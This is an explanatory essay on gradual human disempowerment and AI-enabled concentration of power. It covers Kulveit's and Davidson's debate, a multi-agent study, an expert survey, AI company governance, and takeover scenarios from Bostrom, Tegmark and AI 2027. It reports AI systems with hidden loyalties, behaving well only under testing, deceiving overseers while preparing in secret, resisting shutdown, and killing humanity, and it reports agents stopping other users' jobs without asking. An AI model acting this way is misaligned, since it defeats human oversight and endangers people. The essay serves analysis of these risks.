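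Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term *gradual disempowerment* for the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Most earlier writing on AI risk describes an abrupt takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues think small, ordinary improvements in AI could be enough to make that loss permanent.

### Why institutions serve people

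Large institutions generally treat people tolerably well. Companies make things people want to buy, and most governments keep the streets fairly safe. People bring some of this about on purpose, by voting, shopping around, striking or suing. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of it has a less visible cause, which is that institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A parcel company needs drivers who are healthy and can read an address, so it benefits from clinics and schools even if its shareholders don't care about drivers. And because people fill every post, somebody can always refuse an order or leak a memo.

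AI could remove companies' need for human workers. Deliberate pressure such as strikes would then weaken too, since machines would already do the work. Companies would go on pursuing profit as before, without any hostility to people but with less reason to consider them. Where treating people badly is already profitable, as with subscriptions that are hard to cancel, AI would make companies better at it. Managers who disliked the trend would find it hard to resist, because a company that kept slower, more expensive people involved in its decisions would lose business to one that did not.

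Every known large institution has needed people, so it is hard to say how much of the decent treatment people receive from institutions depends on their being needed, and how much on law, habit and conscience.

### The economy

In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) goes to people as pay for their work, which is a rough measure of how much producers depend on human labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, a rough measure of how much producers depend on pleasing human customers. Both kinds of dependence protect human influence, but they are linked, because wages pay for much of consumer spending.

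Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their basic needs.

In a hypothetical economy, consumers buy 70 of the 100 units produced each year. AI then raises output to 2,100 units, and consumers buy 210. People are three times as rich, but they buy only 10% of what the economy produces. The rest might go to companies building power stations and data centres for other companies. Displeasing consumers could once have cost producers 70% of their income, but would now cost them 10%.

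Relative loss can still turn into absolute loss if data centres outbid even these richer households for land, water and electricity.

### Culture

People have always created, passed on and consumed culture. This has limited which ideas could last, because a group whose beliefs left its members unable to feed themselves would eventually lose out to other groups. The limit has been loose enough to allow plenty of cruelty, but it has kept cultures roughly compatible with human survival.

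AI could further weaken people's influence over culture by writing the songs and the news, choosing who sees them, and becoming the friend with whom people discuss them. Reliance on AI advice would speed this up. Ideas could also pass from one AI system to another without any person needing to believe them or benefit from them. In the bleakest scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become a resource in cultural battles between AIs. The systems would compete for human attention and loyalty, presumably for as long as people still had votes, money or legal rights worth winning.

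### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out orders. A government that exploits its workers too heavily collects less tax, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. AI could weaken both constraints, because governments could tax AI companies instead of wages and use machines for much of the work of armies and police.

Countries that depend on oil give some idea of the result. Political scientists have often found that governments with oil income answer less to their citizens, though Norway, which was a strong democracy before it found oil, shows that this is not inevitable.

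Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what existing law means. People could then keep all their formal powers while having less and less influence over the outcome.

### How one loss leads to another

At present, people can use their influence in one area to regain influence they have lost in another. Workers mistreated by companies can vote for better labour laws. Citizens mistreated by their government can strike, or use books and songs to persuade others that it must go.

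Through the same connections, losing one kind of influence can weaken the others. If wages disappear, people will depend on payments from a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that earn most of the money can spend some of it on lobbying for favourable laws. If companies' AI systems produce most of the culture, it might portray these changes as progress, leading voters to ask for more of them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if all three kinds of influence weaken together, people will have no way to restore any of them.

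### Earlier accounts with no single culprit

Two earlier essays described failures of this kind. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a society that gets better at achieving what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not what people want, such as safety. The parcel company made the same mistake when it counted scans instead of deliveries. Christiano pictured this happening throughout society until people could no longer understand or correct what was going on.

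Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) concerns a world with many powerful actors. In one of its stories, companies automate one department after another and trade more and more with each other, until they use up resources that people need to live. Critch drew attention to processes that continue no matter who carries them out. For example, closing one company in the story would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

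### Whether people are still instruments

Only some of the people in these accounts can be called instruments, and most of those only for a time. The economy as a whole has no goal and nobody runs it, but the companies in it have goals. A driver who works for an AI-run company serves that company's goal in just the way described earlier.

More people may come to work like this before machines replace them. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) points out that the robotaxi company Waymo first made its cars reliable inside fenced-off areas with new roads and sunny weather. He expects companies to make other AI systems reliable by rebuilding human work around what the systems can do, and this prospect worries him more than an AI rebellion. In a depot rebuilt this way, people would do whatever work the AI systems left over.

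Once machines could do everything companies still needed people for, people would be bystanders rather than instruments, because no company's plan would depend on them. Bales's term "disenfranchisement", humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, describes this stage better than "instrument" does. Culture is the exception, because if several AI systems were competing for a person's loyalty, that person might be an instrument of all of them.

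People could find it harder to escape being used as instruments when no single AI is using them. They can bargain with one AI that needs them, or try to switch it off. If thousands of companies and agencies each contribute a little to the problem, none of them can end it alone by agreeing to stop.

### How likely it is that everyone loses power

Opinions differ widely on how likely gradual disempowerment is. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if AI does what its users and developers want. He doubts that people would survive it for long. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, is more cautious. Its guide *Gradual disempowerment* calls the problem potentially very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

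Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of robot growth, is more sceptical. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He thinks the convincing versions of this scenario nearly always turn into one of those two.

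His first objection is that humanity as a whole would keep its wealth even if people no longer earned wages, though a few people would become very rich. The income would go to the owners of the machines, who are people and can have AI invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, the ease of making more of them would push those wages down towards the cost of running them, so the systems would save little, and governments could tax what they earned.

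Kulveit answered in the comments that shares and tax revenue are worth something only while a state enforces the rules, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Another commenter, replying on his behalf, explained that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit added that people can own something in name and have no say over it. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue for "His Majesty", though the monarch no longer decides how to spend it.

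One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, after which other monarchs found it wise to give way. On this reading, the history is closer to a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders. That is a fair correction about how kings lost control, but the example still shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power.

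Davidson argues that even if AI makes all culture, people with money will still decide what sells. He also expects people to copy those who visibly flourish rather than those AI has hooked on junk. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what customers want. His example is anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, though the people who run them from India and Pakistan have very little money.

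A reader offered a more hopeful comparison. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no writer on its side was as witty. AI could make wit so easy to produce that groups with 1% of the resources could be as entertaining as everyone else, and people would then choose whatever suited them.

Davidson's strongest objection is that he cannot see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would all lose power if each had a truthful superintelligent adviser, since they would be few enough to make a deal. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large institutions, whose leaders often serve the organisation more than they direct it. He adds that if a government's AI were aligned to the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it produced, and if it were aligned to the president personally, the country would be on its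 way to a dictatorship.

Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought they might see it and accept it. A leader could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards, and once some leaders did this, their rivals would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders might also fail to cooperate because they could not agree on how to divide the gains. The co-author worried most that safe AI might perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition would prevent anyone from using it. But that is a route to misaligned AI, and Davidson says the argument depends on misalignment.

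Kulveit and Davidson also use "aligned" differently. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and makes no gross errors when those wants conflict. Such an AI could faithfully serve a company that was harming the public. Even under this definition, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Davidson seems right that Kulveit and colleagues have not shown how the last few powerful people would lose their power. But he accepts more of their argument than his ratio suggests. He finds it much more convincing that the same pressures would disempower nearly everyone except those who own capital and control AI, without anyone trying to seize power. He counts that outcome as concentration of power. Whether a few owners keep their power matters little to a driver who has lost his wage and political influence.

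### Whether people could respond in time

A takeover might be over before anyone could react, but Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would give people years to watch it happen, understand it better than they can today, and use AI to help fix it. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment. Reasonably well-aligned systems would make progress and help build better ones. Systems that deliberately sabotaged the work would be seeking power, which is the familiar takeover problem. Mild misalignment could last for decades only if the systems fell between these two cases, which he allows could happen.

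In reply, one commenter asked why political leaders with access to good advisers so often choose bad ones. Davidson agreed that this mattered more for relative than for absolute disempowerment. AI advisers would probably warn people that they were all about to die, but might not warn them clearly enough that the future was becoming much worse than it could have been.

People can most easily correct an institution while it needs their work, taxes and votes, but that is also when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong. By the time the harm is obvious, they might have lost the means to do much about it. Davidson's plan to wait is safest if people keep some ability to correct institutions.

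Davidson tried to construct the most persuasive version of the argument himself. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths about where society is heading. People who give warnings seem to be insulting everyone else, and more people adopt ideologies in which nothing of value is being lost. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

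### When everyone has their own agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a small part of this picture with current AI models. They gave several users a shared resource that could not satisfy them all. In some runs, one AI agent (the *coordinator*) acted for everybody. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The researchers tried up to five models in 77 scenarios of four kinds. The table shows the share of the best possible result that two of Anthropic's models achieved in three of these settings.

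| What the users shared | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Limited time to test and merge software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

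In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived.

The group could do badly without any agent having a hostile goal. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. When the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on some other companies' models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

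These results support the claim that when agents each serve their own user, they can leave the users worse off as a group. They are weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because the users lost computing time and appointments in a simulation and kept all their power over the agents. They also do not show that people would have managed better without AI, because the comparison was with a single AI that served everyone.

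Many of the failures were easy to fix. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's score. In the meal and trip scenarios, a rule that made agents read their messages before ordering fixed most of the failed runs. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent to direct the others. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to add a lead agent or a new rule when such systems develop on their own. A lead agent for a whole economy would also hold a lot of power, so this remedy could replace one of Davidson's problems with another.

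### What AI risk experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI, AI making decisions that reduce human control, and people feeling disempowered or losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. This risk is broader than gradual disempowerment, since it could happen to one person at a time.

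Almost half of the panel, 127 experts, claimed expertise in loss of agency. It was not among the five risks that the panel rated most severe, or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. But the experts still gave it about a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. This range is inferred from the ratings for all 24 risks, which were all at least 5%, with only five other risks above 10%.

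The panel put concentration of power at 11% with the same precautions. Like Davidson, it considered concentration of power the likelier of the two, but by a much smaller margin, at most a little over twice as likely. The comparison is loose, because Davidson was thinking of a future in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned, while the panel counted any catastrophe within five years that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to things like rights and democracy.

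The ratings may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than good forecasters do. The rating for loss of agency may instead be too low. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine an attack reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change, and the survey asked about a five-year period, which would leave out most of a process that took twenty years.

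## Rule by a few people through AI, and how it differs from loss of control

Davidson expects that if most people lose their influence over society, a few others will probably gain it. Rule by a few has always been limited in practice because the soldiers, officials and workers a ruler depends on may refuse to cooperate.

In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces officers declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal failed in Beijing in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters and the army went in without him. Refusing stops a ruler only if many people do it at once or if he cannot replace those who do.

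AI could replace the workers whose cooperation a ruler needs. If software assessed taxes, machines patrolled the streets and robots drove the parcel vans, a ruler could lose the support of nearly everyone and still govern. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* similarly argues that industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which helped democracies flourish, and that artificial general intelligence would probably reverse this.

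### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI loyal to particular leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

A soldier may refuse a ruler's order because he owes obedience to the law as well as to his commander, and because he has his own opinions and a family to consider. An AI system in his place would obey whatever its designers had trained it to obey. If a head of government had it trained to follow his orders alone, he would not need the support of any troops. Designers could instead train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might refuse more reliably than soldiers do, since it has no family that anyone could threaten. Whether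 replacing people with AI removes this check on a ruler therefore depends on who decides what the AI must obey, and on whether anyone else can inspect the result.

Inspection may fail if the builders cheat. The head of an AI company could have a system trained to behave normally while secretly serving him, and ministries, banks and armies might then buy it. If AI did most of the work of building later models, the loyalty could pass from one model to the next with few people able to notice. Everyone else would consider such a system misaligned, although it would be aligned with the person who planted the loyalty. Ordinary tests might not expose it, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it.

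Exclusive access is dangerous even if the AI has no hidden loyalty. Suppose one project's best system is far better at planning, persuasion and computer security than any system outside the project. The few people who can use it have an advantage over opponents with weaker AI. If the system also speeds up AI research, a project a few months ahead may widen its lead.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against such uses, enforce them on their own leaders, let auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's models could not affect all of that work.

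How soon any of this could happen depends partly on robots. Arresting people and guarding buildings is physical work, and humanoid robots are still scarce, so for some years a ruler would need human police. But AI could watch those police for signs of disloyalty and let him manage with fewer of them. The argument also assumes that his opponents lack comparable AI. If courts, opposition parties and neighbouring states had systems about as good as his, AI might help them detect a plot as much as it helped him carry one out.

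### Who can overrule the leaders of an AI company

Two of the three risk factors could begin inside an AI company, so it matters who can overrule the company's leaders. Anthropic disclosed its voting structure on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single share, called Class F, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many shares the public buys.

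Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three. Before the share sale, ordinary shareholders elected two of those three and investors with preferred shares elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). Trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

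Readers of the filing disagree about who holds the real power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to make hostile takeovers harder.

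Anthropic's structure leaves open who would decide whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, but the safety committee of the controlling non-profit has explicit authority to halt a release.

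The filing is good evidence that outside investors cannot replace Anthropic's leaders. This could help the founders turn down a profitable but unsafe release, but it also protects them from shareholders who think they are being reckless. The filing is not evidence that the founders want political power or could take it. Many technology companies give founders extra votes, and 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Shareholder votes are also weak evidence about Davidson and colleagues' risk factors, which concern whom a model obeys and who can use the strongest version.

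OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how far legal control can differ from actual control. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The employees could overturn the board's decision because OpenAI could not function without them. Staff could use the same power to stop a leader, but they would lose it if AI did their research.

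### The intelligence curse and the oil states

People could also be worse off under leaders who never seize power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they gain wealth and power from people's work. Once AI does that work better and more cheaply, the incentive disappears. Drago expects the outcome to be settled within one to five years of that point.

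Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and later brings in extra tax worth $15,000 in today's money. A government that cared only about revenue would pay for it. If AI cut the value of the pupil's skills by four-fifths, the extra tax would be worth only $3,000, and the same government would do better to spend the money on a data centre. Companies would face a similar choice about trainees. In the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses "pyramid replacement", in which firms automate the most junior jobs first and work upwards. A parcel company, for example, would stop hiring trainee planners, then replace their managers, and might end with a few owners giving instructions to AI.

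Drago and Laine's term "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Kulveit and colleagues also compare AI to oil income, which lets a government be less accountable to its citizens, but in Drago and Laine's account somebody clearly remains in charge.

Researchers disagree about whether the resource curse exists. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the income. If that is right, the effect on democracy depends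 heavily on who collects the money. Income from AI would go first to the companies that own the systems, so a government might come to depend on a handful of companies instead of on its citizens.

AI could weaken people's position more than oil does. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff his army and ministries, but AI might do those jobs too. His subjects can also learn skills that employers abroad will pay for, and emigrate. If AI did the valuable work in every country, employers abroad would not need those skills.

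However, a government that loses the incentive to look after people may still have the means to do so. Kuwait and Qatar, monarchies funded largely by oil and gas, give their citizens free schools and hospitals. If AI raised the revenue of the government in the example 20-fold, the same school would take up a twentieth of its former share of the budget, and a ruler who cared only slightly about children might keep it open. His subjects could live comfortably, but they would have little to bargain with if he changed his mind.

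The Gulf monarchies also suggest that being needed is not enough to protect people. Foreign workers do most of the work there but have far fewer rights than citizens. They have little power to demand more because employers can easily replace any one of them. Work gives people influence only if they can withhold it and are hard to replace. Norway, the usual hopeful example, is a poor test of Drago and Laine's claim because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, so their government still needs them.

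### Four questions about who is in charge

The table compares loss of control, meaning that nobody can correct or stop the AI, with concentration of power in its pure form, in which AI does exactly what the rulers tell it. "Loss of control" can also mean that people can no longer reach the goals they set, but most people under a dictator are already in that position.

| | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
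|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | A few people | The AI pursues a goal that no person gave it or can now change |
| What is everyone else for? | Whatever the rulers want from them, possibly including admiration | Whatever helps the AI's goal, until machines do it better |
| Who could reverse it? | The rulers, or rivals close to them | Nobody, unless the AI has a weakness or a rival |
| How might it end? | The rulers die, quarrel, relent or lose control of their AI | The AI stops needing people, or another AI defeats it |

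A parcel driver might not notice whether a few people or the AI itself was in control, and he would be an instrument in either case. But human rulers need food and breathable air, so they have reason to keep the planet habitable, whereas an AI with a goal unrelated to human needs might not.

A human ruler might also want something from people that machines could not provide. Robots could do physical work for him, but he might want to be admired by people. People could therefore remain instruments for much longer under such a ruler than under an AI whose goals had nothing to do with them. They might also suffer more, because some rulers enjoy humiliating or punishing people and an indifferent AI would have no such motive, so neither outcome is better in every case.

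Concentration of power seems easier to reverse than loss of control, because one person changing their mind could be enough. Many dictatorships have also ended or softened when the dictator died. But a ruler could order his AI to keep enforcing his laws after his death. Nobody alive could then change them, which would be loss of control even though the AI had never disobeyed anyone.

### How one could turn into the other

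A ruler might also lose control of his AI while he is still alive. He may have dismissed his generals because the AI seemed more reliable, which would leave him without their help if it proved unreliable. The risk is greatest while he is seizing power, because he has to give the AI a great deal of power at once and cannot have many people supervising it, since any of them might expose him. If the AI had a goal of its own, it would be well placed to pursue it then.

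A successful coup would also be some evidence that the AI was obedient, because it was able to take over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it. The evidence would be weak if the AI still needed that person, because an AI with an alien goal might hand over power and wait until it no longer needed them.

Such an AI might have good reason to keep a human ruler in place. Laws require a signature, foreign governments want somebody to negotiate with, and soldiers may be more willing to obey a president than a program. The AI could draft the ruler's decrees, choose what he reads and suggest whom to promote. Despite his privileges, he would be an instrument of the AI like everyone else. Humanity would be disenfranchised in Bales's terms, although the country would look like an ordinary dictatorship to a visitor.

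The ruler himself might not know whether he controlled the AI. He could find out by giving an order that went against the AI's goal and seeing whether the AI carried it out. If he only ever gave orders the AI had suggested, he would never run that test, and he would be as dependent as Oberman's driver.

Trying to prevent one outcome can make the other more likely. Someone who worries about an AI takeover may want a single, closely guarded project under government control, since fewer developers are easier to supervise and have less reason to race. But that would give a few people exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Someone who worries about tyranny may want many groups to have such systems, but then any of those groups could lose control of one. Drago discusses this tension between centralised AI safety and democratisation in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Drago and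 Laine prefer to protect society against AI catastrophes with better technical defences, spread AI that makes ordinary people more capable, and bring institutions closer to ordinary people.

Some measures help with both dangers. An auditor who searches a model for a loyalty planted by its makers may also find a goal that emerged by accident in training. A central project could let several bodies use its best system and require their agreement before anyone changed what the system obeyed. This would make a coup harder without adding developers, but the bodies would have to stay independent of one another. A government that feared an imminent takeover might also act without waiting for their agreement, and a leader who wanted power for its own sake could use the same fear as a pretext for doing so.

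### Lewis's conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis made a more general argument in *The Abolition of Man*, published in 1943. He claimed that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, because whoever learns to control a natural process can use it on his neighbours. He added that it is also the power of earlier generations over later ones. Lewis imagined this process ending when one generation mastered human nature itself and could decide what all its descendants would value. A small minority of that generation, whom he called the "conditioners", would make the decision, so a few hundred people would rule "billions upon billions".

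Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought the conditioners would have far more power and would recognise no moral law above themselves. He believed that an objective morality, which he called the Tao, bound teacher and pupil alike. He compared a teacher who passes on the Tao to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper raising chickens, "making them thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

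In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Carlsmith finds much of C. S. Lewis's argument sloppy but takes the worry seriously. If AI greatly increases people's ability to predict and control the world, some people now living could end up in roughly the position of Lewis's conditioners. This could happen even if they decided democratically, because a single generation is tiny compared with all those that may follow.

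Carlsmith's first objection is that Lewis treats very different kinds of influence as the same. Selling someone a plane ticket gives him another option, which is not comparable to bombing him from a plane. One person's power can also grow without anyone else's shrinking. But Carlsmith accepts Lewis's basic point that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

Carlsmith also denies that shaping someone's values always takes away that person's freedom. Suppose Joe can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy. Joe plans to give the person he creates a powerful machine, and he picks Bob knowing how Bob will use it. In Carlsmith's view, Bob is still free. Nobody threatens him or interferes with his brain, and he can think for as long as he likes before he chooses. His values have a cause, but so do everyone's, and it makes no difference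 to his freedom whether that cause was a person or nature. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to make her like Bob would be different, because she would already exist and would not want to change.

Carlsmith rejects Lewis's claim that influence must be tyranny if there is no objective morality. People who see values as part of nature can still care about the method of influence and whether the other person consents, understands what is happening, and can decline. He would welcome a thought experiment meant to change his moral views but would not want anyone to adjust his neurons directly, which is roughly what developers do when they train AI. He adds that believing in an objective morality would not excuse forcing it on people.

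The case of Bob is a good answer to Lewis when the people in question do not exist yet. It is less help with rule through AI, because the ruler's subjects would already be alive and, like Alice, have wishes of their own. An AI that gradually talked them into loving the regime could meet Carlsmith's conditions only if they understood what it was doing and could refuse.

A ruler can still be guilty of tyranny when his subjects are people he created. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime, and treats this as a real possibility of tyranny. The copies fit awkwardly into the definition of an instrument. Each would sincerely hold the goals he pursued and have no wish to change them, but the dictator would have chosen those goals in advance to serve his own.

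## Scenarios described in books, reports and fiction

Several writers have described in detail how people might come to live under an AI or other machine that they do not direct. Each has to decide the order in which possibilities like persuasion, directed labour and replacement by robots occur, and what people are doing at each stage. Five questions help to compare the best-known scenarios: who or what sets the goals, what people do, whether they understand their position, what happens to them when nobody needs them, and whether anyone can undo the arrangement.

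### One AI in command

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a single AI could take control of the world. He calls a world order with one decision-maker at the top a *singleton*. An AI could establish one if it gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to overpower everyone else.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divides an AI takeover into four phases. At first the AI depends on its programmers to improve it. It then becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself. Next it prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to cooperate, and in the last phase it is strong enough to act openly.

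People are most useful to the AI while it is preparing in secret. Bostrom takes an example from Yudkowsky in which the AI has an internet connection but no body. It works out which proteins would assemble themselves into tiny machines, emails an order for the DNA to a commercial laboratory, and finds somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials. The order looks ordinary to the laboratory's staff, and the person mixing the vials may just think the job is strange. They all serve as the AI's instruments for a few days without needing to know that an AI is involved.

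Bostrom describes people as a possible threat and a store of useful atoms once the AI can build what it wants for itself. The AI might kill them, or it might ignore them and destroy their surroundings by covering the Earth with factories. Nobody could reverse this, because the AI would have no rival left.

People are useful to Bostrom's AI only briefly because it goes almost directly from the laboratory to molecular manufacturing. Estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it would need human workers for years if it had to build ordinary robots in ordinary factories.

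### Rulers that keep people

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark lists twelve ways the world might turn out after superintelligence. In four of them, people live on under an AI that nobody can overrule.

The *benevolent dictator* works out what makes human lives go well and arranges the world accordingly. It ends disease, poverty and crime, and divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. It also forbids people to have weapons, hide from its surveillance or build a rival. The *gatekeeper* prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. The *protector god* helps people so discreetly that they feel in control, and many doubt that it exists. The *zookeeper* keeps some people as curiosities, much as humans keep pandas, and these people know it and resent it.

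None of these AIs needs people to work, so they keep people without using them. The zookeeper comes closest to using them, because it benefits from having people around. Tegmark warns that zoos are designed to please human visitors more than pandas, so people in such a zoo should not expect the best life an AI could give them.

The protector god scenario shows that people can be wrong about whether they are in charge. The people in it would say that they ran their own affairs. By Chin and colleagues' definition they might be right, since they set goals and reliably reach them. But they could not end the AI's influence, because they would not know about it.

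All four arrangements are also likely to last, because a ruler that prevents rival superintelligences removes the one thing that could overthrow it. Even the gatekeeper, which lets people decide nearly everything else, makes one decision they can never reverse.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, covers people's working lives in much more detail. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. The fourth, Agent-4, develops drives to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, but has almost no concern for what people want. In autumn 2027, the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee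 votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

In "AI 2027", the people most useful to the AI at first are those who could still switch it off. Agent-5 gives executives and senior officials better advice than any human could, plays down arguments that go against its interests, and trades favours among them. "AI 2027" deliberately portrays Agent-5 as extremely good at ordinary lobbying, rather than able to talk anyone into anything.

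In the AI 2027 scenario, the misaligned AI Agent-4 stays inside the company that made it, whereas many earlier writers expected such an AI to escape. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains why it stays in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). An escaped AI would have few computer chips and might be caught, while the systems still inside the companies would soon overtake it. An AI that stays can come to direct the company, and then the government, through the people who run them.

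In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI needs builders in 2028. The United States and China set up special zones for new factories, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay and a share in the profits. Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of construction through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. This closely resembles the directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe, but it does not independently support their view, because *AI 2027* basically agrees with Forethought's account of such industrial growth.

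By 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income or keeps up a "charade" of work, in which leaders and managers carry on in their roles. They all know that the AI could overpower them, and they trust it more with each week that it does not. By then the American and Chinese AIs have merged their aims in a joint successor, which people believe is designed to serve both countries.

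In mid-2030 this successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and scans the victims' brains for storage. A few years later, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports on the AI's work and "excitedly approving of everything", which satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 acquired in training.

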